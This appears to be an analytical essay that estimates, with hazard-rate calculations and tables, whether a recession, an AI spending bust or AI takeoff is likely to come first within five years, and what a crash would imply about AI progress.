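e^(−(0.15 + 0.10) × 5) = 29%

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. At least one of the events therefore happens within five years with a probability of 71%. A recession comes first in 60% of those cases, or 43% of all cases, and takeoff comes first in the other 29%. (The three figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

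Other assumptions change the answer a good deal:

| Recession rate | Takeoff rate | Recession first within 5 years | Takeoff first within 5 years | Neither within 5 years | Recession first eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 43% | 29% | 29% | 60% |
| 9% | 10% | 29% | 32% | 39% | 47% |
| 30% | 10% | 65% | 22% | 14% | 75% |
| 15% | 3.4% | 49% | 11% | 40% | 82% |
| 15% | 25% | 32% | 54% | 14% | 38% |

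The 9% rate is based only on the years since the recession that ended in November 1982. Four recessions have begun since then, and economists disagree about whether better policy or good luck made them rarer. The 30% rate is close to the one-year risk that the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel estimated in April 2026, and a risk that high can't be assumed to last for five years.

The survey median for machines that outperform people at every task is 2047. If takeoff came at the same time, that date would imply a takeoff rate of 3.4% a year. A rate of 25% a year gives an even chance of takeoff in less than three years, as some lab leaders expect. Disagreement about AI matters more than disagreement about recessions because plausible takeoff rates vary much more than plausible recession rates.

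A constant takeoff rate is unrealistic, since takeoff should become more likely as models improve. Suppose the rate is 2% in the first year and rises by four percentage points a year to 18% in the fifth, which keeps the average at 10%. The chance that a recession happens within five years and before takeoff is then 46%, compared with 43% at a constant 10% rate. Most of the uncertainty is about the average rate, not how it changes over time.

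### The odds of a spending bust first

A mild recession might do little to AI, so it is more useful to compare takeoff with a bust in AI spending. We have no history of such busts from which to calculate a rate, but we can make a guess from the 15% recession rate. If we assume that half of recessions would bring an AI spending bust, that gives 7.5% a year. Adding 2.5% for a bust without a recession makes 10% a year.

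Some people think a bust is far more likely. One pessimist put the chance of a crash in AI investment within five years at 80% or more, which corresponds to a rate of at least 32% a year. (The formula applies rates continuously, so a rate of 32% means a chance of about 28% in any single year.) Someone who believes that hyperscalers would keep spending through most recessions might choose 5%. With a takeoff rate of 10%, the results are:

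| Spending-bust rate | Bust first within 5 years | Takeoff first within 5 years | Neither within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 35% | 47% |
| 10% | 32% | 32% | 37% |
| 32% | 67% | 21% | 12% |

Under the middle estimate, a bust and a takeoff are equally likely to come first. The chance of a bust coming first is well below the 60% chance of a recession coming first, because many recessions would leave AI spending largely intact. Saying that a funding crisis will probably come first is therefore a much stronger claim than saying that a recession will.

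A bust that came first would also lower the annual chance of takeoff afterwards. If it halved that chance from 10% to 5% for three years, the date by which takeoff was as likely as not to have happened would move back by a year and a half. This would lengthen the wait for takeoff without changing which event came first.

### Why the two events are not independent

The calculation treats a bust and a takeoff as independent, but both depend on how fast AI improves. Fast progress brings takeoff closer and makes a bust less likely, because companies have better products to sell. If progress stalls, takeoff moves further away and investors lose patience.

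Suppose there are two possible worlds, one with fast progress and one with slow progress, and each has a 50% chance of being the real one:

| World | Takeoff rate | Bust rate | Bust first within 5 years | Takeoff first within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 18% | 4% | 12% | 55% |
| Slow progress | 2% | 16% | 53% | 7% |
| Average | 10% | 10% | 32% | 31% |

The averages are almost the same as when the two events were assumed to be independent. But someone who knew whether AI progress would be fast or slow would give a very different forecast. Early signs of its speed, such as test results and the labs' sales, are therefore more useful than a better count of past recessions.

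Fast AI progress could instead make a recession more likely. In Citrini's scenario, it causes a recession by replacing workers, so a recession and a takeoff would become more likely together. Fast progress could also encourage companies to borrow more than they could repay, even with a very good product. A forecaster who expects either effect should raise the bust or recession rate in the fast world, which would narrow the gap between the two worlds' rates.

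### What to conclude about AI from a crash

Some sceptics argue that a burst AI bubble would prove that language models are not a quick path to AGI, because if they were, the companies that make them would earn enough to justify their valuations.

This confuses what AI can do with what its makers can charge for it, since competition could keep prices low. The same sceptics accept that AI could transform the economy while the companies behind it lose money. Investors could also be right that AGI is coming but expect it three years too early, and a company with large debts could go bankrupt in that time.

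A crash would still be some evidence that progress is slow. In the example with two worlds, a bust in the next year has about a 4% chance if progress is fast and a 16% chance if it is slow. Someone who began with even odds should lower the chance of the fast world from 50% to 20% after a bust. The expected takeoff rate would fall from 10% to about 5%, not counting the effect of the compute that labs would lose.

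If a bust should lower the chance of the fast world, a year without one should raise it. In the same example, the chance should rise from 50% to about 53%. Someone who dismisses the AI investment boom as hype but would treat a crash as proof that AGI is far away is counting only the evidence for slow progress.

How much to conclude depends mostly on what caused the crash:

| Cause of the crash | What it suggests about AI progress |
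|---|---|
| Higher interest rates, or a war that cuts off chips from Taiwan | Almost nothing |
| Price competition among labs | Little, since the models may be excellent |
| One large company gives up on AI | Little, unless others follow for the same reason |
| Customers find that AI doesn't save them money | Progress in useful work is slower than tests suggest |
| Much larger training runs produce barely better models | Takeoff is probably further away |

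Several causes would operate together, and commentators would argue for years about which had mattered most. Direct measurements of AI would usually be a better guide than share prices. In the autumn of 2026, for example, AI shares were falling in the same weeks that METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

People would probably change their minds about AI before the measurements came in. After a crash, many would dismiss talk of AGI as a failed sales pitch, and survey respondents would be likely to give later dates for AGI whatever had caused the crash. If interest rates had caused it, the only good reason to expect AGI later would be that labs could no longer afford as much computing power.
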